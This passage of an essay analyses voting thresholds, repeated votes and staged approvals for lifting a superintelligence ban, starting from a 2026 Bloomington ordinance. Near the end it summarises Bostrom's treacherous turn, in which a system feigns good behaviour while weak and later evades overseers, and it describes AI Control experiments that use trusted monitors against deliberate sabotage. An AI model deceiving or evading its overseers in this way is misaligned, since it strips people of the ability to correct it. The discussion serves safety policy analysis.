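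The local report is more likely to be right, because it identifies particular changes and one of them fits what Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Askins writes that the amendments were meant partly to protect ordinary users of AI, and that they also dealt with other issues identified soon after Rollo introduced the ordinance. An October analysis in The B Square Bulletin, a local news site, had raised legal questions about repeal. RedState may have relied on the earlier text. The two accounts also differ on the denominator, since Indiana Public Media describes the requirement as 95 per cent of *eligible* voters. If only 80 million of 100 million eligible people had registered, that threshold would be impossible to reach, whereas one based on the register would require just over 76 million votes.

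The council passed the amended ordinance 7–0 on 4 November 2026, with two of its nine members absent. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on 19 November. She doubted that the city had the authority to regulate the technology and worried that enforcement would mean monitoring private digital activity, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*. She also thought the ban might discourage investment in local research. The reasons she gave did not include the rule for ending the ban.

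The council could next try to override the veto at its meeting scheduled for 2 December. An override needs six votes from the full council of nine, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If all seven supporters attended, the override could still pass with one of them voting no. The six-vote requirement can decide the outcome. The council had voted 5–4 in June to close part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars every year, but an attempt to override Thomson's veto failed 4–4 in July with one member absent, according to Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026). Rollo opposed that override and said the closure would not succeed without community buy-in. He judged buy-in from the divided opinions he had heard, without using a percentage.

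Rollo conceded that his ban on superintelligence was not yet enforceable and told Indiana Public Media that he hoped hundreds of cities would pass similar laws and force national politicians to act. A city's ban can withhold its residents' consent, but it protects them from a system built elsewhere even less than a national ban would. If other cities copied the original clause, a small group in each could also keep the ban in place.

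### Whether the clause could bind the city

The 95 per cent clause would probably not have stopped a later council from repealing the ban. American courts generally hold that a council cannot use an ordinary ordinance to take away its successors' power to make law. Five of the nine members could therefore have repealed the whole ordinance, including the clause, or six if the mayor vetoed the repeal. The clause might also have applied only to the ban's automatic end, not to repeal by the council.

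State law can entrench a local ordinance even when the local council cannot. Counsel Stack's *Repeal of ordinance; timing* (2026) reproduces an Indiana statute on towns that move their elections to even-numbered years. A town that adopts an ordinance under the statute cannot repeal it for 12 years, and after that can repeal it only in the year before a municipal election year. Bloomington would probably need a similar state law to make its council wait for a public vote.

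Bloomington would also need state permission to hold the vote. RedState points out that Indiana's Home Rule Act, which gives cities their general powers, bars them from conducting an election unless the state legislature expressly grants that power. The legislature has sometimes done so. For example, the statute in Counsel Stack's *Effect of a defeated public question* (2026), on public transport in central Indiana, lets a county whose voters reject a proposal put another to them at a later general election. Without such a law for superintelligence, Bloomington could not lawfully have held the referendum that the original clause required.

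## Irreversibility and the cost of a wrong yes

The usual argument for a threshold as high as Bloomington's original 95 per cent is that a country can reverse a refusal but may never be able to reverse an approval. Whether that justifies a higher threshold for lifting a ban on superintelligence depends mostly on how voters make mistakes and what a country can learn by waiting.

### Stakes and majorities

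Suppose a group votes on whether to build a system that is either safe or unsafe. If approving an unsafe system is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the group should approve only if it thinks the system is more than 1,000 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which is a probability of about 99.9 per cent. But a group can be that confident without 99.9 per cent of its members voting yes, because each vote is a separate piece of evidence.

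The economists Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved how large the majority must be. Let *s* be the chance, before anyone votes, that the system is safe, so that the odds of safety are *s*/(1 − *s*). Each of *n* voters judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the system is safe or not, and independently of the others. A yes vote is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, so it multiplies the odds by that factor. A no vote divides them by the same factor. Each no vote therefore cancels one yes vote, and after *k* yes votes the odds of safety are

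*s*/(1 − *s*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*)

The group should approve when these odds are greater than *L*, the cost of a wrong yes divided by the cost of a wrong no. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the rule:

*k* > *n*/2 + ln[*L*(1 − *s*)/*s*] / (2 ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

The first term is half the votes, and the second is the number of extra votes needed because of the higher stakes. If *L* = 1,000, the odds beforehand are even (*s* = 0.5) and each of 1,001 voters is right 55 per cent of the time, the second term is about 17. The group should then require 518 yes votes for approval, which is under 52 per cent. This rule would approve about one in 100,000 unsafe systems and refuse about 2 per cent of safe ones.

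The second term does not contain *n*, so the lead the yes side needs does not grow with the number of voters. Among 60 million such voters, it would be about 35 votes, a margin too small for officials to count reliably. If voters judged correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time, a lead of about 1,700 votes would be enough. Raising the stakes also changes little, because the formula uses the logarithm of *L*. If a wrong yes were a billion times as bad as a wrong no, voters who are right 55 per cent of the time would need a lead of about 100.

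The number of votes needed depends on the chance of safety before the vote, just as it depends on the stakes. If scientists had established safety with the 99.9999 per cent certainty that Bloomington's ordinance first demanded, the second term would be negative, and 484 of the 1,001 votes would be enough. On this argument, greater certainty from meeting the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence would reduce the public support needed.

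### When voters make the same mistake

Real voters do not judge independently. Suppose each of the 60 million voters in the running example follows one of 25 newspapers, parties, churches or scientific bodies, and that these sources are independent, have equal followings and are right 70 per cent of the time. The 60 million votes then reflect only 25 independent judgements. With *L* = 1,000 and even odds beforehand, the yes side needs 17 of the 25 sources, or 68 per cent, which is 40.8 million votes.

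| Cost of a wrong yes compared with a wrong no | Yes votes needed from 1,001 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | Yes votes needed from 25 independent sources, each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 501 (50%) | 13 (52%) |
| 1,000 times | 518 (52%) | 17 (68%) |
| 1 million times | 535 (53%) | 21 (84%) |
| 1 billion times | 553 (55%) | 25 (100%) |

The stakes thus justify a high threshold when the votes reflect few independent opinions. But a high threshold can also block a safe system, as the 17-of-25 rule would almost a third of the time.

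With still fewer sources, even a unanimous vote is not enough. Unanimous approval from eight sources would raise the odds of safety to about 880 to 1, short of the 1,000 to 1 required. Under one of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries, the decision-maker should ignore the votes when the stakes and the prior odds outweigh all the votes combined.

Voters could also all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that an unsafe system would pass every test and convince scientists, journalists and voters that it was safe. A landslide for yes, even a unanimous one, would then be at most 100 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the odds that it was safe would be at most 100 to 1 afterwards. Raising the threshold would not help, because the deceived voters would meet any threshold.

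Voters may also err more often towards approval. Suppose 80 per cent of voters back a system if it is safe and 55 per cent back it if it is unsafe, perhaps because companies advertise the benefits in either case. A yes vote is then about 1.45 times as likely for a safe system (80 ÷ 55), while a no vote is 2.25 times as likely for an unsafe one (45 ÷ 20). Each no vote is therefore stronger evidence than two yes votes, and the result favours safety only if about 68 per cent vote yes, or 41 million of the 60 million voters. A simple majority would approve every system, since even an unsafe one would get 33 million votes.

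This is the strongest statistical case for a supermajority, but the same calculation can also put the threshold below half. If the public were fearful, with 45 per cent backing a safe system and 20 per cent an unsafe one, the threshold would be about 32 per cent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the people who knew most about current AI were the least favourable to superhuman AI, which hints that uninformed voters may lean towards yes. This is weak evidence, because the survey could not show which group was right. A country could measure voters' lean only from votes on systems whose safety later became known, and there have been no such votes on superintelligence.

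The formula also treats each vote as a judgement of whether the system is safe, but voters in the running example are deciding whether to lift the ban. A voter who is 95 per cent sure that the system is safe may still vote no because she finds the remaining 5 per cent too risky. She has already allowed for the stakes, so a higher threshold would count them twice. A supporter of the higher threshold would have to argue that voters underrate the stakes, for example because much of the harm would fall on foreigners, children and people not yet born.

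### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. Development can't be undone, but preserved land can still be developed later. They showed that an owner who will learn more later about the land's value should be more reluctant to develop it than the expected costs and benefits suggest.

For instance, suppose a safe superintelligence would be worth 100 units, an unsafe one would do 500 units of harm, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is better than never building it. But suppose a test would show in two years whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe system from 100 to 90. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, because the country would build only if the test showed the system was safe. The option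 value is the difference, 41. If the test revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 31, and it would be better to build immediately.

Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns how much evidence a decision-maker should want, not how many votes a proposal should need. A single owner who understands it waits, and a voter who understands it can vote no under any rule. Justifying a supermajority by option value therefore requires showing that voting distorts the decision to wait.

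Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, show how this can happen. In their model, a project costs everyone an amount *c* each year, and a coin toss for each person decides whether they get 1 or nothing from it that year. Voters know their own result for the first year but not the second. If they approve the project in the first year, it runs for both years. If they reject it, they vote again in the second year under the same rule.

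A large electorate votes by simple majority on a bad project with *c* = 0.8. A voter whom the project suits gains 0.2 in the first year but expects to lose 0.3 in the second, an overall loss of 0.1. She would vote no if the vote were final. But if the project fails now, it has an even chance of passing next year, and she expects to lose 0.3 if it does. Her expected loss if it fails now is therefore 0.15, so she votes yes to get the first year's gain, even though she expects the project to harm her overall. Half the voters are in her position, so the project passes about half the time. Under a two-thirds rule, the second vote would almost certainly fail, so she would expect to lose almost nothing if the project failed now, and she would vote no.

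The distortion also hurts good projects. If *c* = 0.2, a voter whom the project does not suit in the first year loses 0.2 and then expects to gain 0.3, so approving is worth 0.1 to her. Under a simple majority she still votes no, because waiting is worth 0.15. Under a two-thirds rule she cannot count on a second chance, so she votes yes, and the project passes unanimously.

If every value of *c* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best threshold is between 7/11 (63.6 per cent) and two-thirds, or about 38 to 40 million votes in the running example. Simple majority is the best rule in the model when there can be only one vote, but when voters can wait it becomes the worst, behind even unanimity.

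These results support a supermajority, but not because the decision is irreversible. When Messner and Polborn let voters sometimes repeal the project in the second year, the best threshold rises. With 51 voters, it is 34 votes if repeal is impossible and 36 or 37 if repeal is usually possible. They also find that if the two votes could have different thresholds, the first should be close to a simple majority and the second at least 63.6 per cent. The model therefore does not support an especially high threshold for the first, irreversible step.

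How well the model fits superintelligence depends on what voters are unsure about. In Messner and Polborn's model, voters do not know how a project will affect them personally, and their interests vary independently. Many people face this kind of uncertainty about how AI will affect their jobs or medical care. But whether a system can escape control is a single fact that affects everyone. Messner and Polborn report that the case for a supermajority gets stronger when voters' interests move together, as they would under a shared danger. It gets weaker the more people already know about what they will want next year, and disappears if they are certain.

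### When a country can learn only by trying

In the models of Arrow and Fisher and of Messner and Polborn, decision makers learn while they wait. But some facts about a policy emerge only after it begins, and in those cases a high threshold can prevent the learning that would justify a yes. In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) studied a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy with a known payoff and a risky one that turns out well for some members and badly for others. Members learn how the risky policy affects them only while it is running. Strulovici found that under majority rule they experiment less than would be best for the group as a whole.

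A simple example illustrates one of his results. Suppose 101 people each get 1 under the existing policy, and a reform would give 3 to each winner and nothing to each loser. Everyone has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The winners find out quickly, but one at a time, and the group can stop the reform whenever a majority wants to. The reform is worth keeping if more than about a third of the group wins.

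Once 50 of the 101 people had turned out to be winners, the other 51 would stop the trial, because one more winner would create a majority that could impose the reform on everyone else. The fiftieth winner would therefore lose the gain immediately, so nobody would want to continue the trial at 49 winners either. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the group never begins. Strulovici calls the two fears that cause this the "loser trap", in which winners force the reform on losers, and "winner frustration", in which the others take it away from the winners. Requiring unanimity for the risky policy would remove the loser trap but make winner frustration worse.

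No fixed threshold is best in every case. Strulovici shows that raising the threshold on a schedule agreed at the start could produce the best outcome, because a good reform should gain more winners the longer it runs. Simpler rules may do as well in practice. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a version of the problem in a laboratory, and simple majority did better than the rule that was best in theory.

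Strulovici's main result applies poorly to a full vote on lifting the ban, because his voters can stop the experiment at any time. He also considers a case where voters learn from catastrophes, so they become more confident the longer nothing goes wrong. A majority that has not been harmed can then continue for too long because it ignores those who have been. An uneventful first year with an advanced AI system might reassure people in this way, even if they could not recover from the first accident. His main result applies better to limited trials of weaker systems, such as a medical AI that a hospital could switch off. Requiring a two-thirds vote for each trial could prevent people from getting the experience that would persuade them either way.

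Researchers might learn enough about safety during a ban, from theory and from systems well below superintelligence, in which case waiting has option value. If the decisive evidence could come only from building superintelligence, a long wait would add little, and the country would have to decide on roughly the evidence it has now. Being forced to decide would not make the decision safer, so this view can support a permanent refusal as easily as an early approval.

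### The cost of delay

Waiting also does irreversible harm, since people who die during a ban cannot benefit from a later approval. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that humanity is like a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence under human control might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

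His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have an average of 40 years left if it is never built. He assumes that if it is built and goes well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which implies about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that building it kills everyone at once, then building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit on *x* would be about 33 per cent.

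The 97 per cent figure is based on an average. At that level of risk, everyone would have a 97 per cent chance of dying at once and a 3 per cent chance of an enormously long life. People who care more about their next 40 years than about a tenth century of life would refuse. Bostrom allows for such preferences in later versions of the model, which also let safety research reduce the risk over time. In those versions, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and research makes almost no progress, the best choice in the model is never to build.

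In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In an online discussion of the paper, he replied that he would not call this the correct view, only a possible part of a better one. Critics object that the paper's result depends on this choice. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

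The paper is still useful for judging how large *L*, the harm of a wrong yes relative to that of a wrong no, should be. If superintelligence would have prevented every death from the first day, a two-year refusal would lead to about 124 million deaths at the current death rate. An unsafe system could kill about 8 billion people, or 65 times as many. In the example with 25 sources of opinion, a ratio of 65 gives a threshold of 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. If only present lives count, a ratio of 1,000 implies a delay of less than seven weeks.

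If the refusal were permanent, everyone alive today would eventually die without the benefits, so the ratio of harm from a wrong yes to harm from a wrong no would be at most 1 to 1 in lives and, on Bostrom's assumptions, about 1 to 34 in years of life. The case for a ratio of 1,000 or more must therefore rest largely on future generations who would never exist after extinction. People who give those generations great weight can reasonably want a much higher ratio than Bostrom's model implies. People who want a high threshold only to protect those now alive need to show that refusals would be short.

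### Strict rules and strategic voting

A strict rule can also change how people vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a jury to be unanimous can make it more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

Suppose a company may build a system only if all 12 experts on a panel agree. Each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and one expert's evidence suggests the system is unsafe. Her vote can change the result only if the other 11 vote yes, because otherwise the panel refuses whatever she does. If those 11 have all found the system safe, her own finding is probably mistaken, so she may do better to vote yes. But the others can reason the same way, so all 12 may vote yes even though several have evidence that the system is unsafe.

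The table gives this model's error rates when safety and danger are equally likely beforehand and the experts think both errors equally bad. In the last row, an expert who sees a warning votes yes 82 per cent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe system approved | Safe system refused |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of 12 must vote yes, and all vote on their own evidence | 4% | 12% |
| All 12 must vote yes, and all vote on their own evidence | About one in 2 million | 99% |
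| All 12 must vote yes, and all vote strategically | 21% | 48% |

With strategic voting, a unanimity rule approves more unsafe systems and refuses more safe ones than a simple majority does. Enlarging the panel would not help, because under unanimity the chance of approving an unsafe system would level off at about 23 per cent. But if the experts are cautious and think a wrong yes is ten times as bad as a wrong no, a unanimous panel approves 0.4 per cent of unsafe systems, compared with 1 per cent when eight of 12 votes are enough. It also refuses 87 per cent of safe systems, compared with 28 per cent.

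People do vote this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six faced a similar choice, and under unanimity many participants voted to convict against their own evidence. But the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that the theory leaves out discussion among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. An expert who can tell her colleagues about a warning has less reason to vote against her own evidence.

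The argument is therefore a reason for any small body that decides by unanimity to share its evidence before voting, but not a reason to avoid a two-thirds rule in a referendum. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, errors become rare in large groups under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, and few of 60 million voters would make this calculation. A cruder version could still matter under a rule like Bloomington's, since people who expect a proposal to fail may vote yes as a protest without considering whether the system is safe.

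### What a vote can show about safety

Most voters would have no evidence of their own about whether a superintelligent system was safe, and would rely on the same few scientific reports. If 40 million people voted yes after a reassuring report, that would show only that they believed it. Consider a system that is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. If four independent research teams, each right 90 per cent of the time, all found it safe, the odds that it was safe would rise to more than 6,000 to 1. If voters had relied on only one of those teams, the odds would be 9 to 1, even if the vote was unanimous.

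A vote can show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, which no test can. If scientists put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough, and *L* depends on how much people care about longer lives, future generations and being able to change their minds. Scientists have no special authority on those questions. If the ballot paper stated the estimated risk, voters would answer them fairly directly. The threshold could not then come from the formula, because a yes vote would no longer be a judgement that the system was safe. Supporters of the threshold would have to defend it as a condition of consent, on behalf of the people it would allow to block approval.

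## Voting twice and approving in stages

A supermajority rule lets a minority block a proposal no matter how long a majority supports it. Some constitutions instead protect existing law by requiring a majority to approve a change more than once. Schwartzberg prefers such rules to supermajorities. If a country protected its ban on superintelligence this way, no single vote could lift the ban.

### Nevada, Sweden and Italy

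A citizen-proposed amendment to Nevada's constitution must win a simple majority at two successive general elections, two years apart. Voters adopted the rule in 1962, and no other state has one like it, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024). The secretary of state resubmits the measure at the next general election under *Nevada Constitution Art. 19, § 2* (FindLaw), so supporters cannot choose when the second vote happens.

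In 2016 Nevadans voted on Question 3, which would have ended legal monopolies in electricity and let customers choose their supplier. It won 72.4 per cent of the vote, with 783,185 for and 299,183 against (Ballotpedia, *Nevada Legislature to Minimize Regulations on the Energy Market*). The next year Governor Brian Sandoval said Nevadans would probably get this choice (The Nevada Independent, *How energy choice, the most expensive ballot question in Nevada history*). In 2018 the same measure lost with 33 per cent of the vote, with 316,951 for and 644,843 against (Ballotpedia, *Nevada Question 3, Changes to Energy Market*).

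Lower turnout explains little of this. About 120,000 fewer people voted on the question in 2018. Even if all of them had been yes voters and nobody else had changed sides, the measure would still have won about 69 per cent. The campaign probably mattered more. Opponents raised $63.59 million in 2018, and 99.3 per cent of it came from NV Energy, the utility that supplied about 90 per cent of the state's population, according to Power Magazine. The two years between the votes therefore gave the public time to hear the case against the measure, and gave NV Energy, which stood to lose its monopoly, time to fund that case. In a vote on superintelligence, the richest campaigners would probably be on the yes side, so they would have to fund two winning campaigns.

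By 2024 Nevadans had voted a second time on 17 measures and confirmed 13 of them. Support fell between the votes in 14 cases, and across all 17 it fell by an average of 8.7 points, or about 6.8 without the energy measure. Some fall is likely whatever voters learn between the votes, because only measures that pass the first vote reach the second, and some pass the first by luck. A proposal that lost 8.7 points would need nearly 59 per cent in the first vote to pass the second, but the change in support varied widely between measures.

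| Nevada measure | First vote | Second vote | Became law? | Would one vote at two-thirds have passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana, 1998 and 2000 | 58.7% | 65.4% | Yes | No |
| Energy market, 2016 and 2018 | 72.4% | 33.0% | No | Yes |
| Top-five primaries and ranked-choice voting, 2022 and 2024 | 53% | 47% | No | No |
| Abortion rights, 2024 and 2026 | About 64% | 63.3% | Yes | No |

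The 2024 figure for abortion rights comes from Mundo Now's *Abortion Rights 2026* (2026), and the 2026 figure comes from the unofficial count in the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada voters approve abortion rights and voter ID constitutional amendments*. A single vote with a two-thirds threshold would have adopted the energy measure, which most voters turned out not to want, and blocked two measures that kept their majorities.

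To amend one of Sweden's fundamental laws, the parliament, the Riksdag, must approve the same wording twice, the second time after an election has brought in a new Riksdag. The aim is to leave time for reflection, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. The election lets voters change who makes the final decision, although they choose a party for many other reasons too.

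The interval between the two votes depends on the electoral calendar. The Riksdag first approved an amendment allowing the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship in May 2026, and gave final approval on 11 November by 292 votes to 51, according to Entrevue's *Sweden* (2026). Six months may be too short for a scientific test to finish or for enthusiasm to fade.

The Riksdag recently decided that two simple majorities were not enough to amend the constitution. From 1 April 2027, an amendment will need the support of at least half of all members in the first vote and two-thirds of all members in the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). ConstitutionNet describes the change as a response to democratic backsliding in Europe. Five parties alone gave it 243 of the 349 votes in November 2026, ten more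 than the new two-thirds threshold requires, so the higher threshold was not imposed by a narrow majority.

The right-wing Sweden Democrats opposed the change and asked for a referendum on it between the two votes. They needed the support of a third of all members but lost by 257 to 70, according to the Riksdag. Such a referendum takes place on election day and can only block an amendment, which happens if most of those taking part vote no and the no votes exceed half of the valid votes in the election. This is a rejection quorum, and because people are already voting in the election, opponents gain nothing by staying at home.

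Under Article 138 of Italy's constitution, each chamber of parliament must pass an amendment twice, at least three months apart, and more than half of all its members must vote for it the second time. If two-thirds of each chamber support it in the second vote, it becomes law without a referendum. Otherwise, one-fifth of the members of either chamber, 500,000 voters or five regional councils have three months to demand a referendum, according to the Italian Senate's *The Enactment of a Constitutional Amendment*.

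The same members usually vote both times, so the three months between votes rarely change anything, but the referendum can. Parliament gave final approval to a reform of the judiciary on 30 October 2025, according to JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026), and voters rejected it in March 2026. The no side won 53.75 per cent according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*, and 53.2 per cent according to Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026).

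Some Italian scholars see this referendum as a way for minorities to veto a change that would otherwise take effect by default, according to Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026). That default would be a problem if Article 138 were copied for superintelligence, because the public would never vote if two-thirds of legislators wanted to lift the ban or if nobody demanded a referendum in time. "Strong public buy-in" would require a referendum in every case.

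### What a second vote filters out

Repeating a vote corrects temporary mistakes. Imagine that 28 million of the 60 million voters in the running example normally want to lift the ban, but a company announces a remarkable cancer treatment a month before the vote. Four million people switch to yes, which wins by 32 million to 28 million. By the second vote two years later, the excitement has faded, the yes side is back at 28 million, and the ban stays.

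A second vote, like a higher threshold, does not correct an error that everyone still shares. If the main safety test cannot detect a dangerous flaw, and 42 million people vote yes because they trust the test, they will vote yes again in two years unless somebody has found the flaw by then.

One calculation can combine both effects. Suppose a system is unsafe, and a temporary swing large enough to win happens at one vote in ten. Suppose also that the safety test has a one in 20 chance of missing the flaw, in which case 42 million people vote yes for as long as the flaw stays hidden.

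| Rule | Chance that the unsafe system wins approval |
|---|---|
| One vote, simple majority | 14.5% |
| One vote, two-thirds | 5.0% |
| Two votes, simple majority, nothing learned in between | 6.0% |
| Three votes, simple majority, nothing learned in between | 5.1% |
| Two votes, simple majority, with an even chance that researchers find the flaw in between | 3.7% |
| Two votes, two-thirds, with the same chance | 2.5% |

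No matter how many times the country votes, the figure cannot fall below 5 per cent unless people learn something between the votes. A country should therefore base the interval between votes on how long the research will take, and pay independent teams to look for flaws during that time.

A proposal with a small but steady majority is more likely to pass two simple-majority votes than one supermajority vote. If 32 million of 60 million voters normally support a safe system, and a scare defeats it at one vote in ten, it will win twice in a row 81 per cent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule it would fail every time, because it would be 8 million votes short.

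Requiring two victories in a row also limits how much supporters can gain by trying repeatedly. Irish voters rejected the EU's Nice Treaty in 2001 and its Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and the government held a second referendum on each, with added assurances, and won. A government or a company could likewise bring back a failed proposal on superintelligence every year. If it had a one in ten chance of winning each vote through a lucky swing, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one of ten annual votes, and about an 8 per cent chance of winning two in a row.

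If a law on superintelligence copied the Swedish rule that both votes must approve identical wording, legislators who learned of a useful safeguard after the first vote would have to leave it out or start again. The law could instead allow them to tighten the conditions of an approval between the votes but not to loosen them.

### Permission for one step at a time

A country can also divide the decision into stages. Voters might first allow the training of one named system inside a closed laboratory, then a year of tests, then its use in a few hospitals, with a vote before each step. Some countries have searched for nuclear waste storage sites in this way. Each later vote can draw on evidence from the previous step, whereas a second vote on the same proposal has new evidence to draw on only if someone has done research between the votes.

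Approvals can also expire. If the 60 million voters lift the ban permanently and later regret it, restoring it takes a new vote, which the government may not want to hold. If the approval lasts two years, the ban returns automatically unless voters renew the approval. Expiry matters even more when every change in the law needs a two-thirds majority. Without expiry, 39 million voters who wanted the ban back could not restore it, because they would be a million votes short.

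Which law expires therefore matters as much as when it expires. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress did not renew it. If a ban on superintelligence had a similar end date, AI companies would only need to block its renewal to end it.

Legislatures already grant powers that can lapse or that they can withdraw. Under an amendment the Riksdag adopted on 11 November 2026, it can vote by more than a simple majority to give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis, according to its *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026). It can revoke them at any time, according to its *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026). In Italy, an emergency decree lapses retroactively unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days, according to Verfassungsblog.

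The Italian rule also shows the limit of expiry. Parliament can treat a lapsed decree as if it had never existed, but if the police evicted a family under it, the family has still lost its home for that time. If a permission to run a superintelligent system lasts two years and the system escapes control in the third month, the end date has no effect on it. Expiry protects people only if someone notices the problem in time and can still switch the system off.

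Permissions also need a computing limit that stays effective as the computing needed for a given ability falls. If it falls as fast as Scher and colleagues' estimate implies, a developer working within a fixed limit could, after two years, build a system that would have taken nine times that limit at the start. A short expiry date would let voters or legislators reset the limit.

### Where the last reversible step might lie

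A staged procedure needs its strictest vote before the first step that nobody can undo. Researchers disagree about which step that is. The table lists the main candidates.

| Step | How a country could undo it | What could make that impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a new method for building stronger systems | Restrict its use | Developers elsewhere already know it |
| Training the system | Delete it | The system evades its overseers before they recognise the danger |
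| Using it inside the company | Switch it off and delete it | Thieves have copied it, or it has tampered with other software |
| Selling access to the public | Withdraw access | Hospitals and power companies cannot work without it |
| Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | None | Anyone may hold a copy |

The disagreement mostly concerns the second and third rows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers will have to get the first sufficiently powerful system right without practising on one first. On their view, the country has to refuse before training begins. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a reason to distrust good results from earlier stages. A system with harmful goals might behave well while weak, because misbehaviour would get it switched off, and then misbehave once nobody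 could stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, voters might learn little about the fourth step from three successful trials.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual process. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that slightly weaker systems would probably transform the economy before the most powerful ones existed. Staged votes would suit that world much better, since there would be many steps and each would resemble the one before. Some researchers also think that developers can safely use a system they do not trust. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a weaker but trusted model check a stronger model's code for deliberate sabotage. Together with a small amount of human review, these checks caught most of the sabotage. The experiments used models far short of superintelligence, so the results support treating early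 internal use as reversible but do not support treating later steps that way.

A voter who is unsure when the point of no return comes can still work out where to put the strict vote. They might think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is training, a 50 per cent chance that it is internal use, and a 20 per cent chance that it comes later. A vote held only before public release would then have an 80 per cent chance of coming too late. A vote before training would be early enough in all three cases, but voters would have no test results from the system itself. Later votes are still worth holding, because on these figures a refusal after training but before internal use would have a 70 per cent chance of working. But they cannot replace the first vote, and a lenient first vote would be a mistake even if every later threshold were high.

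### Delay, fatigue and developers who press ahead

Repeated votes take time, which adds to the losses from delay that Bostrom describes. The delay is smaller if the time between votes overlaps with work that has to happen anyway. If a safety test takes two years, voting once at its start and again at its end adds almost no delay. But then people cast the first vote before there is a scientific consensus.

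Voters may also tire. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016), the economists Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson compared Californians who saw the same question at different places on long ballots. The more decisions people had already made, the more often they abstained or voted for the existing law. The paper estimates that 6 per cent of the measures in its data failed for this reason. Fatigue would therefore tend to keep a ban in place, which is the safer error, but a refusal by tired voters would not show what the public thinks.

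Voter fatigue is a more serious problem with an approval quorum. In an electorate of 100 million, if turnout falls from 60 million to 45 million by the third stage, the share of the vote needed to meet a 40 per cent quorum rises from two-thirds to 89 per cent, even though nobody decided to make the test stricter. Holding the votes at general elections, as Nevada does, would help keep turnout up. A country could also leave small and plainly reversible steps to its legislature and hold referendums only on the few that might be large or hard to reverse.

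The objection about developers is harder to meet. After a first yes, companies would have good reason to buy chips, hire staff and train systems just below the legal limit, as if the second vote were a formality. Nevada's governor and policymakers wrongly expected the energy measure to pass. A company that had spent $50 billion before the second vote would tell voters that refusing would waste the money and the jobs. Money already spent is no reason to approve, but the threat to jobs might still sway voters.

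Preparation also shortens the time in which a refusal can take effect, because a developer with everything ready for the next step can begin within hours of a yes vote, or illegally after a no vote. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the ban and its penalties in force between votes and having inspectors check how much computing power each company has assembled. They could also make each permission cover the equipment as well as the system, so that nobody could build the data centre for the third step before the vote that allows it. None of this would bind developers in other countries, who could use the same two years to catch up.

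## What happened in votes on nuclear power and other technologies

Several countries have held referendums on technologies that many of their citizens thought dangerous, most often nuclear power, though none has held one on superintelligence. These votes show how voting rules work when experts disagree about a hazard and developers may already have spent a lot of money.

### Austria's finished reactor

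Austria started building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in 1972. By 1978 the plant was ready, at a cost of about €1.4 billion in today's money, and parliament called a referendum on a law that would let it start operating. The referendum was binding and had no quorum, and a simple majority of valid votes would decide it.

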